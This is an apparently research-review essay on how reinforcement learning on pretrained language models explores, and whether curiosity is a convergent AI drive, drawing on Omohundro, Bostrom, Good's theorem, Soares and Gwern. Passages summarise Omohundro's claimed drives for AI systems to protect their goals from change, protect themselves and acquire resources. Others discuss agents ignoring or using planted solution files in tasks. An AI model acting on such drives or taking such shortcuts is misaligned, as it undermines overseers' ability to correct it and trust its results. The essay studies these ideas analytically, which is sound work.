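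The model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts human moves, was a good predictor of its puzzle accuracy after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly fixed amount of accuracy, and that amount grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics when pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

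For a 20-million-parameter model, the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. By contrast, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning in the larger models, and further pretraining often raised it more.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, though it also strengthened some wrong moves. The pretrained model evidently didn't have every solution ready to use.

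Reinforcement learning can also use the prior before it is complete. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to partially pretrained models and found substantial gains in reasoning after only 25% of pretraining.

### Problems just out of reach

Testing the third prediction requires a corpus whose contents are fully known. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated one in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Their problems are chains of arithmetic presented as stories, for example about animals in a zoo, and the number of operations sets the difficulty. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step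 was right.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had already covered, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per attempt but never pass@128, regardless of which problems it trained on. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved occasionally. This training also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20 operations, almost none of which the pretrained model had solved.

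Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. This could explain part of the earlier conflict over pass@k. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily, while several studies that report new abilities used synthetic tasks that it barely covers.

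A second experiment varied the pretraining data. It included problems of every length in one kind of story, but few or no problems in another kind, all of them two-step. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds at every length. When the second kind made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve those problems. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

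The relocation claim predicts this result, which also shows how little the data need to contain. The examples of the second kind had two steps and the problems had up to 20, so the model must have carried over the longer reasoning from the first kind of story. But 1% is not a small amount in absolute terms, since it comes to about 100 million tokens if the share refers to tokens.

Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that continues next-token prediction on narrower data, is a way to add such coverage deliberately. With total compute fixed, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

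### Knowing the parts without the whole

If pretraining supplies the separate skills, reinforcement learning might be able to put them together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem asks for a sequence of two to four operations that includes both. Qu prepared three small models with different supervised training and then gave each the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table shows accuracy per attempt before and after reinforcement learning, with the later figure averaged over three runs:

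| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 mixed sequences | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

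Three models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, but two never learned to combine them. A few hundred worked examples of combinations made this learning possible, because the model then sometimes produced a complete solution that training could reward.

Qu uses these results to distinguish three situations. If complete solutions already turn up in the samples, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If the model has the skills but never combines them, it needs examples, easier problems or partial rewards first. If it lacks a skill, it needs more supervised training. But measuring skills didn't work as well as measuring complete solutions. Models trained on F and 300 mixed sequences failed almost every test of G alone but used G correctly inside complete answers. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing the separate skills improves the forecast.

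Gemma is the exception. It solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, so one would have predicted from that test that reinforcement learning would fail. Qu then found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, a test of 9,600 attempts would produce no successes about 63% of the time.

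The case shows that the relocation claim can be made to fit any result, because one can always say afterwards that the prior did or didn't contain the solution. Testing the claim requires measuring the prior before training, with enough samples to detect the success rates that training can exploit. Qu's protocol calls for measuring first, but here the explanation came after the result.

### Where exploration still happens

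Gemma's six problems also show that sampling many problems in parallel can find rare successes. At a success rate of 1 in 21,000, sixty-four attempts at one problem would all fail 99.7% of the time, but a run that spreads 128,000 attempts over 2,000 problems would produce about six successes on average. Those few were enough for Gemma to start learning, though this undirected exploration uses a lot of compute.

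Exploration also takes place in the choice of problems. Yiding Jiang distinguishes deciding which problems to learn from and deciding which attempts to make at each problem. Language-model training has put most of its effort into choosing problems. Jiang and colleagues propose that a good training task is one the agent can't yet do perfectly, can learn efficiently, and can solve in a way that doesn't conflict with other tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's "edge of competence" combines the first two criteria. In practice, this means keeping problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within many, and measuring again as the model improves.

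Jiang and colleagues go further and suggest searching for new tasks automatically, with a score of roughly this form:

score(task) = learning potential + a × distance from tasks already found − b × distance from known useful tasks

where a and b are positive weights. The second term is a novelty bonus, but it goes to the search that picks the tasks, and the model that solves them is never paid for novelty. The last term stops the search from drifting into tasks that are new and pointless. Without such a search, they warn, a model that learns from its own behaviour can get stuck. Their example is a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon, visits it more, gets better at using it and eventually never looks anywhere else.

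Explicit pressure towards variety is strongest in systems that look for answers nobody has written down. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, searches for programs that solve open problems in mathematics and computing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs and repeatedly uses a language model to modify some of the better ones and an automatic evaluator to score the results.

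Always modifying the best program would soon bring this to a halt, because the population would fill up with its near-copies. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve avoid this with islands, which are separate populations that evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange good programs. A second device is a method called MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve's developers name it as an inspiration without giving details, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), so the exact rules come from open systems. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms, uses these:

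1. Each island has a grid whose two axes are the length of a program and how much its text differs from the rest of the population.
2. A new program goes to the cell that matches its length and difference.
3. If the cell is empty, the program stays, whatever its score. If another program is there, only the better one stays.
4. At regular intervals, the best programs on each island move to neighbouring islands.

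Suppose the best program scores 0.90. A new program that scores 0.40 is kept if it lands in an empty cell, while one that scores 0.85 is discarded if its cell already holds a 0.88. Keeping any program that lands in an empty cell works like a curiosity bonus given only on the first visit. It changes which programs the model works on next but not the model's weights, so the search can keep odd programs without teaching the model to write them. A weakness it shares with other simple novelty measures is that padding a program with useless lines can also move it to a new cell.

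*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, tested MAP-Elites by replacing it with a simple rule that admits a program if it beats the worst one in the population. MAP-Elites was necessary for beating AlphaEvolve's published results. Exchange between islands was also necessary, but too much of it made the programs more alike and the results worse.

All this fits the fourth prediction well. A language model trained on human text proposes sensible modifications, so the search doesn't waste time on programs that won't run. But designers who want results beyond that text have gone back to rewarding difference. RLVR mostly lacks this pressure because its problems usually have known answers.

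### Stored trials or general reasoning

One could accept most of this evidence but argue that pretraining instead gives the model general abilities, such as following an argument, noticing a contradiction or inferring a rule from a few cases. The model would then use these abilities to work out solutions that no text contains. On this view, what it tries is good because it reasons well, and earlier people's attempts matter only as practice material.

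The best evidence for this is that Llama learned as much from failed Countdown attempts as from successful ones. It can't have been copying answers, so it learned a way of searching. In the synthetic arithmetic experiments, models that had seen only two-step problems in one kind of story learned to solve 20-step ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that the correct solutions to the longer problems often had structures unlike those of the matching problems in the other kind of story. The correct chess moves that were nearly absent before training are further evidence.

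Other results fit it less well. Qu's models could perform both operations but didn't combine them, which a general reasoner should manage easily. The synthetic-arithmetic model learned long chains of reasoning in one setting but couldn't transfer them to another without enough examples. However, these models were very small and may have had little or no general reasoning. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the larger model made a different choice from the smaller one after training on the same data, so size affects what a model learns from its text.

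Self-play is another possible source besides human trials. Shen and colleagues point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from games against itself and became stronger than an earlier version that had begun by imitating people. In chess or Go, a computer can easily play millions of games and determine who won, so the program can explore through self-play without any text. Most language model tasks have no such simulator.

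The two readings overlap, because a habit of checking one's work is both a general skill and something people learned from experience and wrote down. They do predict different results in experiments that researchers could run on an open corpus:

| Experiment | If pretraining mainly passes on stored trials | If it mainly passes on general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all worked solutions to one kind of problem, keep everything else, then apply reinforcement learning | Learning stalls on that kind | Learning continues, perhaps more slowly |
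| Keep those solutions but remove text that shows checking and backtracking | Learning continues | Learning stalls |
| Test problems of equal length with invented rules, at increasing distance from anything in the corpus | Success falls with distance | Success depends mostly on length |
| Search the corpus for the decisive step of each solution that appears only after training | A close match usually turns up | Often there is none |

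Gandhi and colleagues ran something close to the second experiment, adding such text instead of removing it, and the result supports the general-reasoning explanation. Zhang, Neubig and Yue ran a version of the first by leaving out one kind of story, and learning did stall. But they removed the basic vocabulary of those stories along with the solutions, so their result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A cleaner version would keep the vocabulary and elementary facts and remove only the worked solutions, including paraphrases, which are hard to find in a corpus of web pages. It would also need repeating at several model sizes, since a small model might rely on stored solutions where a large one can work out the answer.

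## Do these results count against curiosity as a convergent drive?

Most published recipes for reinforcement learning on pretrained language models don't reward novelty. That seems to contradict an older idea that almost all intelligent agents will seek information because it helps with almost any goal. Whether the two conflict depends on what the idea claims and on what counts as curiosity.

### The claim and its limits

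The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". These include tendencies to improve themselves, behave like rational economic agents, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources.

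Curiosity isn't on the list. The nearest entry is a drive to model one's own operation. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript that he published in 2009, Omohundro derives it in three steps:

1. A system that improves its own software will do better at its goal from then on, so it has a strong reason to make such changes.
2. A change that slightly altered its goals would also last, and by its present goals the result would be bad.
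3. The system therefore has reason to understand itself in detail before it changes anything.

This gives a system reason to learn about itself, but only as a safeguard. A more general reason to learn follows from Omohundro's claim about rational economic behaviour. An agent that maximises its expected payoff will gather information whenever it expects to gain more from better choices than it loses by gathering the information.

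The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He doesn't list curiosity either. He mentions information under cognitive enhancement, because agents that know more tend to choose better, and he limits the point in several ways:

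- Information that will never change a decision is worth nothing to the agent, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake.
- Learning takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage and processing, so an agent may prefer to know less.
- An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own.
- Some goals include not knowing certain things, and ignorance can be an advantage in dealing with others.

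His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. At the other extreme, he expects an agent with nearly unlimited goals to value better thinking very highly if it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

The point about expert advice fits language models well. When a pretrained model works on a school mathematics problem, it has already learned much of the advice it needs from its training text, so Bostrom's thesis would not predict that it searches much for information.

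### What information is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the payoff an agent can expect, provided the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose an agent must choose an action a with an uncertain payoff u(a), and can first make an observation x. Its expected payoffs without and with the observation are

V₀ = max E[u(a)]

V₁ = average over x of max E[u(a) | x]

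where the maximum runs over the available actions. The proof takes three steps:

1. Call the best action without the observation a*. Its expected payoff is V₀.
2. Whatever the agent observes, it can still choose a*. The best action after seeing x is therefore at least as good as a*, given x.
3. Averaged over every possible x, the expected payoff of a* is again V₀. So V₁ is at least V₀.

The two are equal when a* remains a best choice after every possible observation. The information then changes no decision, so its value is zero.

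The size of the gain depends on how uncertain the agent is. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option that gives a reward of 0.6 and a risky one that gives 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Without more information, it takes the option with the higher expected reward. If a free test reveals the risky option's outcome in advance, the agent takes the risky option when it will give 1 and the safe one otherwise, so its expected reward is q + 0.6(1 − q).

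| Probability q that the risky option pays | Expected payoff without the test | Expected payoff with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.840 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.060 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.006 |

The test helps only if it changes which option the agent takes. Without it, the agent would take the safe option when q is below 0.6 and the risky one when q is above 0.6. An agent that is almost sure whether the risky option will succeed therefore has almost no reason to run the test. If running the test reduces reward by 0.01, it raises expected reward only when q lies between 0.025 and about 0.983.

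An unreliable test is worth even less to a confident agent. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.1 at q = 0.5 and exactly zero at q = 0.99 and q = 0.01. At q = 0.99, a bad result lowers the agent's estimate only to about 0.96, so it still takes the risky option.

Even when an agent has a strong prior, information can still be worth getting if the agent can use it many times. If the agent will face the same choice 1,000 times and one free test settles the answer for all of them, the test is worth 6 in total at q = 0.99.

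The theorem is the firmest support for the convergence claim because it holds for any payoff, and so for any goal. But its conclusion is weak, because it gives an agent a reason not to refuse free information, and a reason to seek information only if the answer could change its choice by enough to justify the search. It also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent learns.

For questions that its training text covers, pretraining moves a model towards the top and bottom rows of the table. It doesn't do this for a random door code, where reading the note is worth almost the whole prize.

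### The argument from designers, and the objection to it

Some writers support the convergence claim with the history of AI. Designers kept adding novelty rewards, first to Atari agents and later to RLVR, and developers of evolutionary program search keep unusual programs for a similar reason. Animals had evolved curiosity long before. If so many separate searches for good agents arrived at curiosity, it is probably useful to agents in general.

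The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the searches were. Designers read each other's papers, and many of them tested on Montezuma's Revenge, where bonuses helped much more than on other Atari games. They also faced much the same difficulty, a learner that almost never found a reward by itself. Evolution is better evidence because it was independent of the designers' work, but it operated under conditions that AI systems may not share.

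The inference also confuses the agent's choices with its designer's. Instrumental convergence concerns the means that an agent would choose for its own goals. When a designer adds a curiosity bonus, the designer chooses the means and gives the agent one more thing to pursue. An agent that watches television static to collect its bonus isn't choosing a good means to its original goal.

The lack of a novelty term in a language model's reward doesn't show that the trained model never looks for information. The objection from language models is that they are among the most capable AI systems, yet the published recipes that train them mostly reward correct answers alone, so if agents converged on curiosity, these systems should have needed it too. Like the opposite argument, this objection infers the agent's behaviour from the designer's formula.

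### Curiosity as a value, a drive and a behaviour

Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, separates three things that people tend to run together in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023):

- Curiosity as a value is something people find fun and care about for its own sake.
- Curiosity as a drive is what evolution built into people to make them behave in certain adaptive ways.
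- Curiosity as a behaviour is a set of actions that help, in certain contexts, to work out how the world functions. An agent notices that something surprised it, and keeps attending to it until it has an explanation it can use.

Each can occur without the others. Someone who reads a dull manual to repair a boiler shows the behaviour without enjoying it. The agent watching static has a drive that produces nothing useful.

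Soares accepts that an AI system with difficult goals will probably need to explore, but he rejects the inference that it will therefore value exploration for its own sake. He suspects that such a system would not care about discovery as people do. He makes the same distinction about survival. A robot can avoid walking in front of trucks because a collision would stop it from fetching the coffee, without having any fear of death. He doesn't rule out that an AI system could develop something vaguely like a human drive.

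The difference matters a lot to some of the people Soares argues with, who hope that a curious superintelligence would keep humans around because humans are interesting. Soares replies that even a system with a real curiosity drive could satisfy it more efficiently in other ways.

A curiosity bonus is a reward the trainer gives, which is different from a drive or habit in the agent. It may leave the trained agent with a drive to seek novelty, with only useful habits, or with neither if the trainer removes the bonus early. The absence of a bonus is therefore most directly evidence about the training method.

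### Why a useful strategy needs no separate drive

*Instrumental convergence*, a wiki article also posted on the forum LessWrong, uses plane tickets as an analogy. Nearly everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, which doesn't mean they enjoy buying tickets. An agent can likewise gather information to achieve its goals even if those goals include no term for information. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" for a similar reason, since most people file tax returns but nobody thinks they have a drive to do it.

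The article's other example is chess. A strong chess program usually protects its pawns, but it sacrifices one when that leads to checkmate. A separate drive to keep pawns would make the program play worse, because it would sometimes keep a pawn it should sacrifice, though someone who saw only the usual case might think the program needed that drive.

On this account, a strategy that beats doing nothing isn't necessarily convergent, because another strategy may reach the same goal with fewer resources. A $20,000 ticket gets a traveller to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket leaves more money for everything else. The curiosity bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge beat random noise, the simplest alternative at the time. If pretraining on human text uses resources better, most designers and agents have no reason to converge on bonuses. Broad strategies are also safer candidates for convergence than narrow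 ones. "Acquire resources" is likely to survive any change of technology, unlike "mine them with pickaxes". "Learn what could change your decision" is a broad strategy, but "collect a reward for unfamiliar states" is closer to a narrow one.

A harder case for this view is information whose use nobody can foresee. Someone notices a discoloured patch of soil, digs for no particular reason and finds treasure. It's hard to see how a calculation would have led them to dig. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, answers that the urge to dig reflects which oddities were worth investigating in the past. Another kind of mind could study the same cases, learn that information sometimes turns out to be useful for unexpected reasons, and set aside some time for quick checks. It could also adjust faster than evolution has adjusted human curiosity.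 People were long satisfied with the idea that Thor throws lightning bolts, and students are often bored by the mathematics that explains lightning.

An example in the supplement illustrates the difference between curiosity as a value and curiosity as a behaviour. In it, a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying new kinds. Once further improvements became negligible, it would make the best kind until the end of time. It would have explored far more than any person, without valuing novelty.

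One could observe what an agent does when nothing it might still learn could improve its choices. An agent that explores only for the value of information stops exploring at that point, while one that values novelty continues. The Atari agent that kept jumping over a skull after collecting all the points it could reliably get was not acting on the value of information for its score.

According to the supplement, a superintelligence would most likely use calculation to do what curiosity does in people. But an AI system rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. These would probably not look much like human curiosity, and the system might later replace them with something more efficient. On this view, whether a trainer used a curiosity bonus affects which drives a model starts out with.

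### When does curiosity pay?

Beneath Soares's post is a long reply by the writer Gwern Branwen, who also published it on his own site as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. His starting point is that reinforcement learning produces an ability when the ability raises reward in a particular environment, and otherwise doesn't. An environment that an agent can master without exploring will not teach it to explore. He gives four conditions for curiosity:

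- The environment must contain surprises that the agent can't handle with fixed behaviour, but not so much randomness that nothing it learns is of any use.
- The agent must be able to act on what it learns. Plants can't, and herbivores gain little from it.
- The agent must live long enough for knowledge to repay the cost of getting it, and this is why the young are more curious than the old.
- The agent must be able to remember what it found.

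If any of these is missing, Gwern expects curiosity to disappear. Several of the results on language models fit this. A mathematics problem in RLVR contains nothing to discover by acting, since the question supplies the facts. The games in ARC-AGI-3 do contain things to discover, and a model's score on them tripled when the test software let it keep more of its earlier reasoning.

Gwern mainly argues that AI systems can avoid the conditions that made animals curious. A kitten has to play at hunting because no one can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with a trained network and adapt to its body within seconds or minutes. An AI system could also learn from human data, practise in simulation, or pool the experience of a large fleet in which simple random variation produces enough discoveries. He suggests that people, with their errors and excessive exploring, may have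 recorded so much that a network need not explore for itself. This is close to the relocation claim.

Exploration can even come from incurious agents. In posterior sampling, each agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it is given the evidence, and acts as if it were certain. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots considers one theory of where the food is 90% likely and another 10% likely. About ten robots will follow the less likely theory. None of them is trying to test it, but the fleet finds out whether it is right, and every robot receives the result.

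RLVR somewhat resembles posterior sampling, since each of 16 attempts at a problem can commit to one approach and the update pools the results. The resemblance is loose because the model's probabilities measure how likely it is to write each approach, not how plausible the approach is. An approach can become rare because another succeeded more often early in training, whereas in posterior sampling a hypothesis becomes rare only when the evidence counts against it.

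Gwern also dismisses architectures with built-in drives, such as Agent57, because they "seem to never go anywhere". That underrates Agent57, a 2020 DeepMind agent that used novelty rewards and was the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark. But he is right that language models, which now dominate the field, developed differently.

Another commenter beneath Soares's post instead expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives unless their developers make a considerable effort to avoid them. The commenter grants that a superintelligence could behave curiously through planning, but asks how a system would become superintelligent in the first place. Curiosity drives add to the reward signal, so a system can improve by playing freely when no one is scoring it.

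This argument is about how a system becomes intelligent, so showing what a finished superintelligence would do doesn't answer it. RLVR provides some evidence against it, since models improved a great deal with rewards for correct answers and, in the published recipes, without a curiosity drive. However, the commenter was describing free play without reward. Language models have mostly avoided that situation because they start from human text and have many problems with known answers. The argument still has force where neither is available, and undisclosed recipes may already use something like a curiosity drive.

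A model could also acquire a curiosity drive without a bonus. *Instrumental convergence* suggests that humans have curiosity as a separate drive, rather than valuing information only as a means, because their ancestors learned by reinforcement for a very long time before any of them could plan. Evolution could not depend on these animals working out that information would be useful, so it made information rewarding in itself. RLVR also reinforces whatever preceded success, so if looking around often comes before a reward, training may leave a habit of looking around that persists where it is useless.

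The same process can also make models explore less, as it did when Ye and colleagues trained small models on tasks alone. That fits Gwern's view that training produces whatever the environment rewards, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that curiosity appears in any capable learner.

### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

In 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg gave a more precise reason for adding rewards. Reinforcement learning usually treats the designer's measure of success and the reward the agent learns from as the same thing. Singh and his co-authors separated the two and searched for the reward that made an agent most successful by the designer's measure. An agent with unlimited time and computation does best when the two are identical, but a limited agent often does better with a different reward, which may be given partly for things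 that have no value in themselves.

Suppose an agent can plan only three steps ahead, and a large prize lies eight steps down an unfamiliar corridor. The agent sees no reason to enter. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places would lead it down the corridor to the prize. An agent that could plan further ahead would weigh the chance of a prize against the length of the walk, and the bonus could only distort its decision.

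Overconfidence is a limit of the same kind. Return to the choice between the safe and the risky option, and suppose that the test now costs 0.05, that the agent believes q is 0.99, and that the trainer adds a bonus of 0.1 for running the test. The value of the bonus depends on whether the agent's belief is correct:

| True frequency with which the risky option pays | Payoff without the test | Payoff with the test, after its cost | Effect of the bonus on real payoff |
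|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.946 | −0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 | +0.250 |

Good's theorem guarantees only that the agent will not expect to lose by looking. That doesn't protect the agent in the lower row, because an overconfident agent expects to gain almost nothing. The agent holds the same belief in both rows, so it can't tell which one it is in.

This matters for language models because Jin and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO makes a model more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. Training can therefore create the kind of limit that a bonus repairs. This may partly explain why Dai and colleagues' surprise bonus worked best when applied early and then removed, although they didn't test this explanation.

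The result by Singh and his co-authors also explains why Atari designers kept using curiosity bonuses. The Atari agents began with no knowledge and had severe limits, and a better learning algorithm later removed much of the bonuses' advantage. The pattern is less clear for language models. The weakest ones have not gained the most from novelty rewards, because small models have many weaknesses that these rewards can't fix.

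All real agents have limits, so added rewards may always be useful. But the reward that best addresses a particular limit need not reward novelty. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent earned rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which made the distant goal reachable by giving the agent nearer ones.

### Exploration by the training process and by the agent

So far, "exploration" has meant two things. A training process explores when it samples different attempts and uses their results to change the model. A trained agent seeks information when it acts because of what the action may reveal, and then uses what it learns. In the door-code task, making 64 random guesses is exploration by the training process, but the agent is not seeking information. If the agent instead begins every attempt by walking to the next room to read the note, it is seeking information, and the training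 process hardly explores.

Omohundro and Bostrom make claims about agents that choose means to their goals. A training algorithm has no goals of its own, and its designers decide whether to include a bonus. The results therefore bear on the convergence claim to different degrees:

| Finding | What it concerns | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Most published RLVR recipes have no curiosity bonus | Training process | Trainers can get good results without paying for novelty |
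| Bonuses added to mathematics training gained about two or three points | Training process | Paying for novelty adds little where sampling already finds correct answers |
| Pretraining text contains the results of earlier trials | The period before reinforcement learning | People and earlier models bore much of the cost of exploring |
| Training on tasks alone made small models explore less | Trained agent | Reinforcement can weaken information-seeking |
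| Several agents passed over planted solutions | Trained agent | Being able to use information doesn't ensure that an agent will look at it |
| Rewards for reaching checkpoints also raised task success | Both | Agents that trainers paid for discovery learned to benefit from it |
| Later models mastered unfamiliar puzzle games | Trained agent | Capable agents can seek information well, for reasons that developers haven't disclosed |

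The objection about the missing curiosity bonus relies on the first two rows, which concern the training process. The relevant findings are about trained agents, and they are mixed.

### The case that the results do count against the claim

The strongest argument that these results count against curiosity as a convergent drive uses Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that is present unless someone counteracts it. As far as is known, no one tried to remove curiosity from the small open models that Ye and colleagues tested. Their trainers rewarded success on tasks, and the models became better at tasks and worse at exploring. By Omohundro's definition, then, curiosity was not a drive in these models.

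The planted solutions strengthen the case, because low value of information can't explain why the agents didn't use them more often. On the command-line tasks, using the planted file raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by up to 37 percentage points and took an action or two. An agent that estimated the value of information well would have opened a file called solution.sh nearly every time, unless it had a reason not to use it.

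Someone making this case can also point to the history of training methods. Language models solved many hard problems with ordinary sampling and a good prior, although researchers had expected for years that agents would need a reward for novelty to solve them. Bonuses added later brought modest gains. If there is a simpler way to get the benefits of curiosity, designers have no strong reason to build it in, and the argument from their repeated choices is much weaker.

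The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently advanced". The agents that explored worst were mostly small or some way behind the frontier. Claude Opus 4.5 explored Ye and colleagues' environments thoroughly, and GPT-6 Astra did well on unfamiliar games. Information-seeking may appear only above some level of ability. But if defenders can always answer that an incurious agent wasn't advanced enough, the claim can't be tested. They need to state in advance the level of ability at which agents should begin to seek information.

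### The case that they don't

The opposing case is that the theory predicts most of these results. Information is worth little to an agent that already has a strong and accurate prior, and nothing when it can't change a decision. Most RLVR research used mathematics problems, where the model can't gather facts by acting and pretraining had already covered the subject heavily. A rational agent wouldn't seek information there either. Bostrom's thesis includes these limits on the value of information, so incurious behaviour on such problems can't refute it.

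The theory also predicts that information-seeking will appear where an agent lacks important facts and is able to use them. The best models do seek information in these situations. Claude Opus 4.5's notes helped a much smaller model with its tasks, so Opus had found useful information. Astra couldn't have solved its games without testing what the controls did. If these models had no curiosity bonus in training, they are good examples of a convergent strategy, because they learned to gather information while pursuing something else. If they did have one, developers returned to curiosity bonuses for the tasks where curiosity should matter most.

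According to the relocation claim, curiosity was part of the process all along, because many of the people whose text the models learned from were curious, and some of them explored only for that reason. No one has trained a capable language model on the writing of a species that lacked curiosity, so the success of present models can't show that intelligence develops without it. This supports the view that someone had to explore, but it doesn't imply that a model trained on the results will have a curiosity drive of its own or care about discovery.

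The planted solutions are also the hardest result for this side to explain. One possible answer is that Omohundro and Bostrom describe what agents have reason to do, and limited agents often fail to do it. That is a fair defence of the thesis as a claim about reasons, but it gives up part of the prediction about behaviour. If agents as capable as gpt-oss-120b can ignore information that would nearly double their success rate, then the fact that information is useful for almost any goal is only weak evidence that a particular agent will seek it.
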